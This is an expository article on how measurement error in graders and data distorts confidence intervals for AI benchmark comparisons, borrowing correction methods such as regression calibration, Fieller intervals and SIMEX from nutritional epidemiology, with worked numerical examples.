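# Measurement error and confidence intervals in AI benchmark claims: what the correction used in nutritional epidemiology would change

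## Confidence intervals, slopes and graders

A benchmark for AI models is a set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. The result is usually the share of answers that pass, which developers, regulators and forecasters use to compare models and judge how capable or safe they are. This share is uncertain for two reasons. The questions are a sample of those the evaluator could have asked, so a different set would have given a somewhat different score. The marking also contains mistakes, which are a form of measurement error, the difference between a quantity's recorded value and its true value. Researchers in nutritional epidemiology, the study of how diet affects disease across populations, have dealt with measurement error for decades because much of their data consists of people's reports of what they ate. They have developed ways to correct both an estimate and the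 margin of uncertainty around it.

A typical benchmark claim is that model B beats model A by 7 points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 11. This interval would result if each model answered 1,000 questions, and 66% of A's answers and 73% of B's received a passing mark. The interval's width depends on the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate across many repeats of the study with fresh questions. For a share p of n answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.5 points for A and 1.4 for B. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 2.05 points. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the interval extends 1.96 × 2.05, or about 4 points, to either side of 7.

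If all the assumptions behind the calculation were correct, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals computed over very many studies would contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage. An interval from 3 to 11 does not mean that the true gain has a 95% chance of lying between 3 and 11, because any one interval either contains the true value or does not. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this reading among the common fallacies in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. When an assumption fails, the coverage of an interval labelled 95% can be 60%, or close to zero, and the interval's width does not show this.

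### A gain between two models is a slope

Most results on measurement error concern regression slopes. A slope is the change in an outcome per unit change in an explanatory variable: in a dietary study, say, the change in blood pressure per extra gram of salt a day. The gain of one model over another has the same form. Let y be 1 if an answer receives a passing mark and 0 if it does not, let x be 0 for answers from model A and 1 for answers from model B, and fit the line

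y = β₀ + β₁x + e

by least squares, where e is whatever the line leaves unexplained. Since x takes only two values, the best-fitting line passes through the average of y in each group. So β₀ is A's score, 0.66, and the slope β₁ is the gain, 0.07.

The dietary literature is relevant here, but a study of salt and blood pressure usually has its doubtful measurement in x, the salt intake, while a comparison of models has it in y, the score. The evaluator knows exactly which model wrote each answer, so x is not in doubt.

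### The ordinary benchmark error bar

Until recently, most question-and-answer benchmark scores were reported without a confidence interval. The standard reference for adding one is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) by Miller, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions and estimates the model's average score over that population. The formulas for the standard error and the 95% interval are the ones used above.

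Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, and a group carries less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, against 0.44 without it. When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can narrow the interval by taking the difference question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's work, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval of 3 to 11 in the example would shrink to about 4 to 10.

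Such intervals can change what a reader concludes. In Miller's worked example, one invented model scores 2.5 points higher than another on a mathematics benchmark (interval 1.2 to 3.8), but 3.1 points lower on a coding benchmark (−7.2 to 1.0) and 2.7 points lower on a multilingual one (−6.1 to 0.7). The second model wins on two of the three benchmarks, but only the first model's lead in mathematics has an interval that excludes zero. Miller also calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, an evaluator needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true 3-point difference 80% of the time.

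Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept Miller's interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue that it understates uncertainty on those with fewer than a few hundred. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Miller's interval suits the wider population but is too wide for the fixed set, so a difference between two models can be reliable on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

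All of this concerns the choice of questions and the luck of individual answers. Miller writes the score on question i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts and εᵢ is the chance element in a single attempt. There is no term for the grader, meaning whatever marks the answer. If a grader lets through half of a model's wrong answers to some question, xᵢ rises, and the formula counts the rise as skill. The resulting interval is a sound one for the average mark the model would receive over all possible questions. Whether it is also sound for the share of answers that are truly correct depends on the grader.

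### Graders and their error rates

The simplest grader is an answer key, as in a multiple-choice test. Coding benchmarks mostly use a test suite, a set of programs that run the model's code and check its behaviour. For open-ended answers, the grader is a person or, far more cheaply, another language model, called a judge.

Any of these can fail in two directions, and it takes a table of counts to see both. Suppose that experts have established the truth about 300 answers, which the grader then marks:

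| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marks correct | 180 | 30 |
| Grader marks incorrect | 20 | 70 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the grader marks correct, here 180 of 200, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect, here 70 of 100, or 0.70. Youden's J is their sum minus 1, here 0.60. It equals the gap between how often correct answers pass (90%) and how often incorrect ones do (30%), so a perfect grader has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. A grader that passes everything also has a J of 0, even though its sensitivity is 1. The grader in the table agrees with the experts on 250 of 300 answers, or 83%, which looks better than a J of 0.60 but doesn't show whether the grader more often passes incorrect answers or fails correct ones.

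Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulate a judge with these same error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that methods such as Miller's take the evaluator's labels as true. To test what happens when some labels are wrong, they set the true accuracy at 21 values from 0 to 1, drew 1,000 answers at each, and repeated the exercise 10,000 times. The naive interval, computed as if every label were right, had near-zero coverage at all but a few of the 21 values. The exceptions were around a true accuracy of 75%, where the wrong answers that pass and the right answers that fail cancel out. This judge is fairly poor, and a better one would distort the results less. But a larger benchmark would not help, since it would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating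 evidence from epidemiological studies* explains that a larger study reduces random error, but systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that some of the random uncertainty a judge adds also does not shrink with more questions, because it comes from the choice of judge and prompt.

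Test suites, like judges, make both kinds of mistake. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public programming tasks, and had five experienced engineers review each task that an automated filter had flagged. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions and so reject working code, which lowers sensitivity. Others check too little and pass incomplete fixes, which lowers specificity; the engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In an audited subset of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, at least 59.4% of the problems had tests that reject correct solutions, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so this figure does not apply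 to the whole benchmark. But the subset was 27.6% of the total, so at least 16% of all the problems are faulty.

To compare a test suite with human graders, the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified and decide whether they would merge each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that pass rates were about 24 percentage points higher under the automated tests than under the maintainers. By comparison, a score of 60% on the benchmark's 500 tasks has an ordinary error bar of 4.3 points either way. Part of the gap arises because maintainers also reject working code that is badly written. Whether that counts as grader error depends on what the score is meant to measure. The maintainers were also noisy graders, accepting only 68% of 47 human-written patches that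 the projects had already merged. METR rescaled its results to allow for this, but its intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68% itself, which is about 13 points either way with 47 patches.

### Where the error sits

How much harm a measurement error does depends on which variable contains it and how the error relates to the true value. *Measurement Error*, the US National Cancer Institute's primer for nutrition researchers, describes the main cases.

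In dietary studies, the error is usually in an explanatory variable, as when a researcher relates heart disease to the fat intake that people report on a questionnaire. The same problem arises in AI when someone uses benchmark scores to predict something else, such as how much time a model saves programmers. The error can also be in the outcome, as in a trial of dietary advice where the researcher asks participants afterwards what they eat. Comparisons of two AI models have this kind of error whenever an imperfect grader marks their answers.

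In classical error, the measured value equals the true value plus independent noise with mean zero. The error is roughly classical when researchers estimate protein intake from nitrogen in a 24-hour urine sample, or when evaluators estimate a model's score on a large question bank from 200 questions drawn at random. In Berkson error, the true value equals the assigned value plus independent noise. This happens when a researcher assigns everyone in a group the group's average intake, or when an evaluator assigns every question in a category the category's average difficulty.

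For a straight-line relation with one explanatory variable, the primer's results come to this:

| | Error in the explanatory variable | Error in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Slope shrinks toward zero | Slope unbiased, less precise |
| Berkson | Slope unbiased, less precise | Slope biased |

The top right cell is the easiest to verify. If the measured outcome is y plus noise, the noise adds to the error term e in the regression equation. The slope stays the same, but the points scatter more widely around the line, and the ordinary standard error, which is calculated from that scatter, increases accordingly. Classical noise in an explanatory variable can't be absorbed into e this way, and it multiplies the slope by an attenuation factor, λ, usually between 0 and 1.

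An extreme case explains the bottom right cell. Suppose an evaluator replaces each mark with the average accuracy for that category of question, whichever model wrote the answer. Because the two models answered the same questions, their scores become identical and the gain disappears. Regression calibration, the most common of the dietary methods, makes a similar replacement, substituting the expected true value given the measurement for each doubtful value. This leaves Berkson error, which is harmless in an explanatory variable. Applying the same replacement to an outcome, without regard to which model wrote the answer, would create a bias.

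It would be convenient if graders made classical errors, since these leave a gain unbiased. With right-or-wrong marks they cannot. A grader can only mark a wrong answer too high and a right answer too low, so the error depends on the truth. Dietary reports have a milder form of the same defect, which the National Cancer Institute calls the flattened slope: people who eat little tend to over-report, and people who eat a lot tend to under-report. For the grader in the table of counts, the average mark is 0.30 for incorrect answers and 0.90 for correct ones, or

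average mark = 0.30 + 0.60 × truth

with truth equal to 1 or 0. The multiplier is Youden's J. A true gain of 10 points between two models would therefore show up as 6.

That calculation requires the grader to have the same error rates for both models, in which case the error is non-differential. In dietary research, this is a fair assumption when people fill in a questionnaire years before any of them falls ill. It is a fair assumption for a grader if, for example, both models write in similar styles and the grader is not told which model wrote each answer. Error is differential when it differs between the groups being compared. Patients who already have a disease may recall their past diet differently from healthy people, which epidemiologists call recall bias. Similarly, a grader may pass more of one model's answers because of their style.

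Differential error can make one model appear better than another when the two are equally accurate. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on A's answers, and 0.95 and 0.60 on B's, which are longer and more confident. It then passes 0.90 × 60% + 0.30 × 40% = 66% of A's answers and 0.95 × 60% + 0.40 × 40% = 73% of B's. With 1,000 questions each, the evaluator would report that B beats A by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 11).

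Coding offers at best suggestive evidence that real graders differ this much between models. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the same study. The automated tests do not check code quality, so if "correct" means fit to merge, they overstate GPT-5's performance more than the Anthropic models'. But the maintainers reviewed only 30 to 63 test-passing patches per model, too few to measure a difference of a few points in error rates.

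## Why error in the explanatory variable makes a slope's interval too narrow

When the explanatory variable is measured with error, as in most dietary studies, the ordinary confidence interval for the slope is centred on the wrong value and is too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty.

### The naive slope and its standard error

Suppose a researcher wants to know how blood pressure, y, changes with salt intake, x, and that the true relation is

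y = β₀ + βx + e

where e is everything else that affects blood pressure. It has variance σ² and is unrelated to x. The researcher can't observe x and records a reported intake instead,

w = x + u

where u is classical error, with mean zero and no relation to x or e.

The least-squares slope of y on w equals their covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, divided by the variance of w. Since u is unrelated to x and e, it adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at β var(x), the same as with exact data. But it does add to the variance of w, which rises to var(x) + var(u). As the sample grows, the naive slope therefore tends to λβ, where

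λ = var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

is the attenuation factor. On a scatterplot, the error moves each point sideways and leaves its height alone, which stretches the cloud horizontally and flattens the line through it. Hardin and Carroll (2003), in *Measurement error, GLMs, and notational conventions*, demonstrate this with ten simulated points. When they add an error as variable as the true values, so that λ is 0.5, the fitted slope falls from 1.15 to 0.53. The result is an old one. Spearman derived a version of it for correlations more than a century ago, as van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, point out.

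The squared standard error of a least-squares slope is the variance of the scatter around the line, divided by n times the variance of the explanatory variable. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in *Introduction and Outline*, the notes for a short course on measurement error, give the scatter around the naive line as σ² + (1 − λ)β²var(x). The second term is the part of salt's effect that the flattened line misses. The variance of w is var(x)/λ, so

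squared standard error = λ[σ² + (1 − λ)β²var(x)] / (n var(x))

If the data were exact, the variance of the estimated slope would be σ²/(n var(x)). The extra scatter from measurement error raises the naive standard error, and the factor λ lowers it.

Now let β = 1, var(x) = var(u) = σ² = 1 and n = 400. Then λ = 0.5, and a typical study gives these results:

| Analysis | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
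|---|---|---|---|
| Exact data | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Naive | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| Corrected, λ known | 1.00 | 0.087 | 0.83 to 1.17 |

The correction divides the naive estimate and both ends of its interval by λ. In practice researchers must also estimate λ, and the uncertainty in that estimate usually widens the interval further.

A λ of 0.5 is not extreme for dietary data. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of five large validation studies in which reported energy intake explained less than 10% of the variance in true intake. If the error in those reports were classical, λ would be below 0.1.

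### Wrong centre and wrong width

The naive interval is a sound 95% interval for λβ, which is not the quantity the researcher wants. As n grows, the interval closes in on λβ and its coverage of β falls towards zero. With β, var(x) and σ² still equal to 1, the formulas above give these approximate coverages:

| Sample size | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 89% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 83% |
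| 400 | under 0.1% | 48% |
| 1,600 | under 0.1% | 2% |

Even an error that makes up only a tenth of the measured variation ruins the interval once the sample is large enough.

Calling the naive interval "too narrow" combines two faults, its width and its wrong centre. If the researcher corrected the estimate to 1.00 but kept the naive width, the reported interval would be 0.92 to 1.08. The naive width is λ times the corrected width, here half of it, so this interval would cover the true slope about 67% of the time. That figure depends only on λ, so it would be the same with 4,000 participants as with 400. If the researcher instead put the corrected width around the naive estimate, the interval would run from 0.33 to 0.67, still far from 1. In this example the wrong centre is the main reason the naive interval misses the true slope, and widening the interval without moving it would hardly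 help.

In smaller or noisier studies, the interval is more likely to contain the true slope despite its wrong centre, because it is wider. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, simulated a weak relation between blood pressure and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, with a λ of 0.625 and 5,000 datasets for each setting. Coverage of the uncorrected 95% interval fell from 91% to 45% as the sample grew from 125 to 1,000, while coverage with regression calibration stayed at 95%. (The formula above gives 44% at 1,000, close to the simulated 45%.) With 500 participants and a much stronger relation, in which the explanatory variables accounted for 75% of the variance in the outcome, the uncorrected coverage was 0%, because there was little other scatter to widen the interval.

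Whether the naive interval is also narrower than the one from exact data is a separate question. Comparing the two standard errors shows that it is narrower only if

λβ²var(x) < σ²

In the example, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1, so the naive interval is narrower than the one from exact data, with a width of 0.17 rather than 0.20. If the true slope were 2, the left side would be 2, and the naive interval would run from 0.88 to 1.12. That is slightly wider than the exact-data interval of 1.90 to 2.10, but still half as wide as the corrected interval.

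This condition explains why accounts of measurement error can seem to disagree. According to van Smeden and colleagues, the error often makes standard errors larger, but a biased estimate can also have a smaller standard error. Because λ is below 1, the naive interval is always narrower than the exact-data interval when the true x explains less than half the variance in y, and most dietary relations are much weaker than that.

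Greenwood, Gilthorpe and Cade (2006), in *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, show the effect in simulated studies of 1,000 people with a true slope of 1. As they raised the variance of the error from 1 to 9, the average estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the standard deviation of the estimates fell from 0.05 to 0.02. They say the shrinking standard errors give "a false sense of precision". Relative precision got worse, because the standard deviation rose from a tenth of the average estimate to a fifth.

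### How epidemiologists describe the problem

Nutritional epidemiologists usually describe the harm from measurement error as bias and a loss of statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Keogh and White (2014) describe it this way for a single variable with classical error in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, as do Bennett, Landry and colleagues (2017) in *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers 126 studies. Neither paper discusses the width of the interval at length.

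In *Correcting for Bias in Relative Risk Estimates Due to Exposure Measurement Error*, Spiegelman and Valanis (1998) analyzed data from 675 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians who handled chemotherapy drugs. Participants reported how many doses they mixed each week and whether they had recently had a fever, and 56 of them also kept a work diary. The correlation between the reports and the diaries was 0.70. Spiegelman and Valanis call this a moderate amount of error and warn that it is likely to bias the estimate and make the usual interval understate the variability in the data. Without correcting for the error, they estimated that fever was 6% more common among people with high exposure than among those with low exposure (95% interval 3% to 7%). After correction, the figure was 17% (4% to 26%). The estimate nearly tripled, while the interval became more than five times as wide, partly because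 it now included the uncertainty about the error itself. They presented the analysis to demonstrate the method and did not claim a definitive finding about chemotherapy drugs.

Other corrections have a similar effect. In clinic data on pregnant women, Nab and Groenwold found that creatinine rose by 1.18 units for each 10-point increase in blood pressure (0.14 to 2.23). After allowing for the error in a single blood pressure reading, they estimated a rise of 2.04 units (0.22 to 4.23). The uncorrected interval was about half as wide but still contained the corrected estimate, as one would expect in a study this imprecise.

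A more extreme example is a US health survey that related breast cancer to saturated fat intake, which participants reported in a single 24-hour recall. More than three quarters of the variation in the recalls appeared to be error. Carroll and Ruppert report a naive coefficient of −0.97, with a standard error of 0.29, which would mean that fat protects against breast cancer. The corrected coefficient is −4.67, with an interval from −10.37 to −1.38. But the naive result depended heavily on the three people with the highest recorded fat intake, none of whom had breast cancer. Recoding those three as cases, a change to 0.1% of the data, would have moved the naive coefficient to −0.53. Correcting for measurement error multiplies the whole naive estimate, including any part that is due to chance.

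Correcting the slope does not recover the lost information. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* (2010) notes that an analyst who knows enough about the error in an exposure can undo the bias but not the extra variability. In the example with 400 participants, the corrected standard error of 0.087 is what 133 participants with exact data would give. The National Cancer Institute's rule of thumb is that classical error multiplies the effective sample size by λ, which would give 200. The rule works for weak relations, but the loss is greater when the slope is steep.

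### Why the naive test of "no effect" survives

The naive analysis is still valid for testing whether a slope differs from zero, which is often all researchers want to know. If β is zero, λβ is zero too, so the naive interval has the right centre. The extra scatter also disappears, because it is proportional to β². Carroll and Ruppert conclude that the naive test has the correct false positive rate when there is one explanatory variable. Simulations by Greenwood and colleagues support this. When the gene-diet interaction they were testing for did not exist, the test gave false positives 5% of the time at every level of error.

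The correction doesn't change the test result either, at least when λ is known, because it divides the estimate and the standard error by the same number. Their ratio stays at 11.5 in the example. Spiegelman and Valanis found essentially the same P value before and after their correction, even though they had estimated the error from only 56 people. But the corrected and uncorrected analyses both have less power than an analysis of exact data, which would give a ratio of 20. In simulations by Greenwood and colleagues, the detection rate for a true interaction of 0.5 fell from 87% with no error to 16% with the largest error they tried.

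A naive finding that more salt goes with higher blood pressure can be sound even when the interval around the size of the effect is badly wrong. A naive finding of no significant effect is weaker evidence, because the measurement error may have hidden a real effect.

### When the result does not apply

The derivation assumes classical error in a single explanatory variable. If the same noise in the example were in y instead of x, the scatter around the line would double and the slope would stay at 1, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.14. This interval is wider than with exact data and has the right coverage, as long as the outcome is continuous, like blood pressure.

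Differential error in the outcome lowers a confidence interval's coverage. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* (2021) simulates trials whose outcome is self-reported diet. The naive interval covered the true treatment effect in 100% of simulations under classical error, but in 0.6% to 89.8% when the error changed over time or differed between treatment groups.

Berkson error in x is harmless to a straight-line slope for a similar reason. With w as the assigned value and w + u as the true intake, the equation becomes

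y = β₀ + βw + (βu + e)

The noise adds to the scatter around the line but leaves the slope on w equal to β, and the ordinary interval widens to match. This assumes that errors are independent between people, but estimates of workers' radiation doses can share errors because one dosimetry system produces them all. In simulations based on dose records from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* (2017) reports that uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true slope 62.4% of the time, compared with 93.6% after correction.

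Matters are less predictable when a regression includes several variables. With two mismeasured variables, the naive slope on the first tends to

Λ₁₁β₁ + Λ₁₂β₂

where β₁ and β₂ are the true slopes. Λ₁₁ plays the part of λ, and is usually between 0 and 1. Λ₁₂ is what the National Cancer Institute calls a contamination factor: it carries some of the second variable's effect over to the first. Depending on its sign and size, the naive slope can be too small, too large or of the wrong sign.

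Measurement error in one variable can also bias the slope on another variable that is measured exactly. Greenwood and colleagues simulated an exact exposure together with a mismeasured confounder, a variable related to both the exposure and the outcome. Both had a true slope of 1. With an error variance of 1, the average slope on the exposure was 1.29 when the two variables had a correlation of 0.5, and 0.72 when the correlation was −0.5. With an error variance of 9, the averages were 1.46 and 0.54. The standard deviation of the estimates stayed at about 0.08 throughout, so a researcher could not have detected the bias from the width of the intervals.

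The naive test is no longer reliable. If the exposure had no effect, the same contamination would still give it a slope of about 0.29 when the correlation is 0.5 and the error variance is 1. With a standard error of 0.08, the researcher would find a statistically significant effect about 95% of the time. Carroll and Ruppert show that the naive test is still valid for the hypothesis that none of the mismeasured variables has an effect. They also show that it is typically not valid for testing one of those variables alone, or for testing an exactly measured variable in the same regression.

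A larger sample makes these false positives more likely because it narrows the interval around the biased slope. Zoh and colleagues note that nutrition researchers tend to give the largest cohort studies the most weight, although these may be the most exposed to the problem. They also show that when only the confounder is mismeasured, the spurious association grows steadily as the measurement gets worse. An earlier analysis seemed to imply that a moderately reliable measurement could be worse than a very poor one. Zoh and colleagues attribute this to the earlier analysis's assumption that the exposure and the confounder were equally unreliable.

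Contamination disappears if the mismeasured variable is unrelated to the variable of interest, as random assignment achieves on average. When two AI models answer the same questions, the mix of difficulty is the same for both. Adjusting for a poor measure of difficulty will therefore not bias the estimated gain between the models, provided that the answers are marked correctly.

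## How nutritional epidemiology corrects the slope and its interval

Dividing a naive slope by λ removes the bias, but nutritional epidemiologists never know λ exactly. They estimate it in a validation study, in which a smaller group of people provide both the cheap measurement and a more accurate reference measurement. The corrected interval must therefore allow for uncertainty in both λ and the naive slope.

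### Cheap questionnaires and costly references

Researchers usually want to know a person's average intake over months or years, which nobody can observe directly. Most large studies rely on a food frequency questionnaire, in which people report how often they ate each listed food over a period such as the past year. The questionnaire is cheap and takes participants little effort, as Bennett and colleagues note, but it depends on memory. In a diet record, people write down everything they eat and drink as they consume it, ideally for several weeks. Records are more accurate but too expensive and burdensome for most large studies, so researchers often reserve them for validation.

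Chemical markers are better still, because they don't depend on what people report. The National Cancer Institute lists only four dietary components for which a marker can measure the absolute amount consumed: energy, protein, potassium and sodium. For fat, fibre and most other nutrients, the reference is usually another self-report, which has its own errors.

Even a detailed self-report is noisy when it covers a single day. *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* (Rutter, Millard and colleagues, 2023) compared repeat measurements from UK Biobank, a study of more than 500,000 British adults. The median reliability was 0.35 for 22 dietary variables from an online 24-hour recall, which participants repeated about four months later, and 0.85 for medical imaging measures. If the errors are classical, reliability equals λ, so a typical dietary slope would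 shrink to about a third of its true size.

### Regression calibration step by step

Return to the study of 400 people in which the true slope of blood pressure on salt intake is 1 and λ is 0.5. Suppose the researchers also recruit 100 other people from the same population and measure both their reported intake, w, and their true intake, x. Regression calibration then takes four steps:

1. In the main study, regress blood pressure on reported intake. A typical result is a naive slope of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.043.
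2. In the validation study, regress true intake on reported intake. Under classical error, the covariance of x and w is var(x), so this slope estimates λ. A typical estimate is 0.50, with a standard error of 0.050.
3. Divide the naive slope by the estimate of λ, which gives 1.00.
4. Calculate the variance of the corrected slope, which is the square of its standard error:

var(corrected) = var(naive)/λ² + naive² × var(λ)/λ⁴

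With these numbers the variance is 0.0075 + 0.0100 = 0.0175. The standard error is 0.132, and the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 1.26.

The formula comes from the delta method, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near the estimate. For a ratio, the method adds the squared relative standard errors of the numerator and denominator. The standard error of the naive slope is 8.7% of its value and that of λ is 10%, so the standard error of the corrected slope is √(8.7² + 10²), or about 13% of its value. Rosner, Willett and Spiegelman published a correction of this kind, which also allows for error in λ, in *Statistics in Medicine* in 1989.

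Researchers can get the same slope by replacing each reported intake in the main regression with a prediction of the person's true intake. They calculate the prediction from the reported intake, using a calibration equation from the validation study. But software that treats these predictions as exact data will give the interval for a known λ, 0.83 to 1.17, and such intervals would contain the true slope only about 80% of the time. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, a review of environmental studies, therefore lists adjusting the variance as a separate step.

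The size of the validation study limits how much a larger main study can help:

| People in the validation study | Interval, main study of 400 | Interval, main study of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.57 to 1.43 | 0.61 to 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.74 to 1.26 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 400 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 1,600 | 0.82 to 1.18 | 0.94 to 1.06 |
| λ known exactly | 0.83 to 1.17 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

With 100 people in the validation study, the interval cannot be much narrower than 0.80 to 1.20, however many people fill in the questionnaire.

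Researchers can get a narrower interval if the 100 people belong to the main study, because they then have those people's blood pressures as well as their true intakes. Regressing blood pressure on true intake in those 100 alone gives an interval of 0.80 to 1.20, compared with 0.74 to 1.26 above. Efficient regression calibration averages this direct estimate with the calibrated estimate, giving more weight to the more precise one. If the calibrated estimate comes from the other 300 people, the combined interval is 0.84 to 1.16. The gain is much smaller when the outcome is a rare disease, since 100 people might include no cases.

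### Other ways to get the interval

The delta method gives a symmetric interval, but the error in a ratio with an uncertain denominator is not symmetric. If the estimate of λ is too low, the corrected slope can be far too high. Fieller's method allows for this by testing each candidate slope b. If b is the true slope, then the naive slope minus b times the estimate of λ has a mean of zero and a variance of var(naive) + b² × var(λ). The interval contains every b for which this difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. In the salt example, Fieller's interval is 0.77 to 1.31, close to the delta interval. With only 20 people in the validation study, it would be 0.66 to 1.81, while the delta method would give 0.53 to 1.47.

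Fieller's interval has no finite limits when the 95% interval for λ includes zero. This could easily happen with a poor questionnaire. If λ were 0.1 and the validation study had 20 people, the interval for λ would run from −0.03 to 0.23. The researchers could not rule out that the questionnaire carries no information about intake, so they could not put limits on the slope. The delta method would still produce a finite interval, which would be misleading.

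The bootstrap replaces the formulas with computation. The researcher draws people at random from the data, with replacement, repeats the whole correction on the new sample, and does this many times. The middle 95% of the corrected slopes form the interval. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *mecor*, which describes a software package for these corrections, recommend drawing the validated and unvalidated participants separately. They compare the methods on a simulated dataset of 1,000 people, about a quarter of whom have an exact measurement:

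| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.414 | 0.357 to 0.470 |
| Corrected, λ treated as known | 0.493 | 0.425 to 0.560 |
| Corrected, delta method | 0.493 | 0.420 to 0.565 |
| Corrected, Fieller | 0.493 | 0.422 to 0.567 |
| Corrected, bootstrap | 0.493 | 0.419 to 0.573 |

When λ is estimated from about 250 people, the choice of method hardly matters. The decision to correct matters more, because the corrected estimate lies outside the naive interval.

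Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, is another correction, and it needs only the variance of the error. The researcher adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the measurements, records how the slope shrinks, fits a curve, and extends it back to zero error. In the salt example, adding noise with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance would lower the slope from 0.50 to 0.40, 0.33, 0.29 and 0.25. A quadratic curve through these points gives a slope of 0.75 at zero error, so it would remove only half the bias.

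Nab and Groenwold found the same weakness in simulations, where the median coverage of SIMEX intervals was 85%, against 95% for regression calibration. With 10,000 participants, SIMEX coverage fell to about 50%. SIMEX intervals tend to be narrower, as *Measurement error adjustment in essential fatty acid intake* reports for data on diet and cognitive decline, but a narrow interval is no advantage if it is centred on the wrong value.

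### What the correction did to real estimates

Studies of disease usually report a relative risk, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another, or an odds ratio, which is nearly the same when the disease is rare. Researchers estimate these with logistic regression, whose slope is the logarithm of the odds ratio. They therefore divide the log odds ratio by λ, and interval widths are also best compared on the log scale.

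The best-known application is a 1990 paper in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, in which Rosner, Spiegelman and Willett extended the method to several mismeasured variables. They replaced λ with a matrix of coefficients from the validation study, which also removes the bias that error in one variable causes in another's slope. According to the paper, similar methods already existed, but none gave an interval that included the uncertainty from the validation study. Rosner and his colleagues applied their method to a prospective study of breast cancer, correcting for error in reported fat, calories and alcohol.

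The table shows their results alongside those of Nab and Groenwold's study of sodium and hypertension and the pharmacy study by Spiegelman and Valanis. The last two columns show the factors by which the correction multiplied the log estimate and the width of its interval.

| Exposure and outcome | Naive ratio | Corrected ratio | Log estimate | Log width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (25 g), breast cancer | 1.33 (1.14 to 1.55) | 1.62 (1.23 to 2.12) | × 1.7 | × 1.8 |
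| Saturated fat (10 g), breast cancer | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.06) | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.20) | × 2.8 | × 2.9 |
| Sodium (1 g), hypertension | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) | 1.12 (0.99 to 1.27) | × 2.9 | × 2.9 |
| Chemotherapy drugs, fever | 1.13 (1.03 to 1.23) | 1.22 (1.04 to 1.43) | × 1.7 | × 1.8 |

In every row, the estimate and the width of its interval grew by about the same factor, so almost all the widening came from dividing by λ rather than from uncertainty in λ. The naive estimates were so imprecise that estimating λ from even a small validation study added little uncertainty. For the pharmacy staff, the standard error of the naive slope was 39% of its value. With 56 work diaries, the standard error of λ was about 14% of its value, which raised the corrected slope's standard error to only 41% of its value. In the salt example, the naive slope is far more precise, so uncertainty in λ contributes more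 than half of the final variance.

The corrected interval in the last row is 1.8 times as wide as the naive one on the log scale. Spiegelman and Valanis write that it widened little, which is a fair description only of the widening due to uncertainty in λ. The factor of 1.8 understates the change, because the two ratios compare different amounts of exposure. The naive ratio is for a difference of 52 reported drugs a week, and the corrected ratio is for a difference of 34 actual drugs a week. Both differences are the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Per drug, the standard error is 2.7 times as large after the correction.

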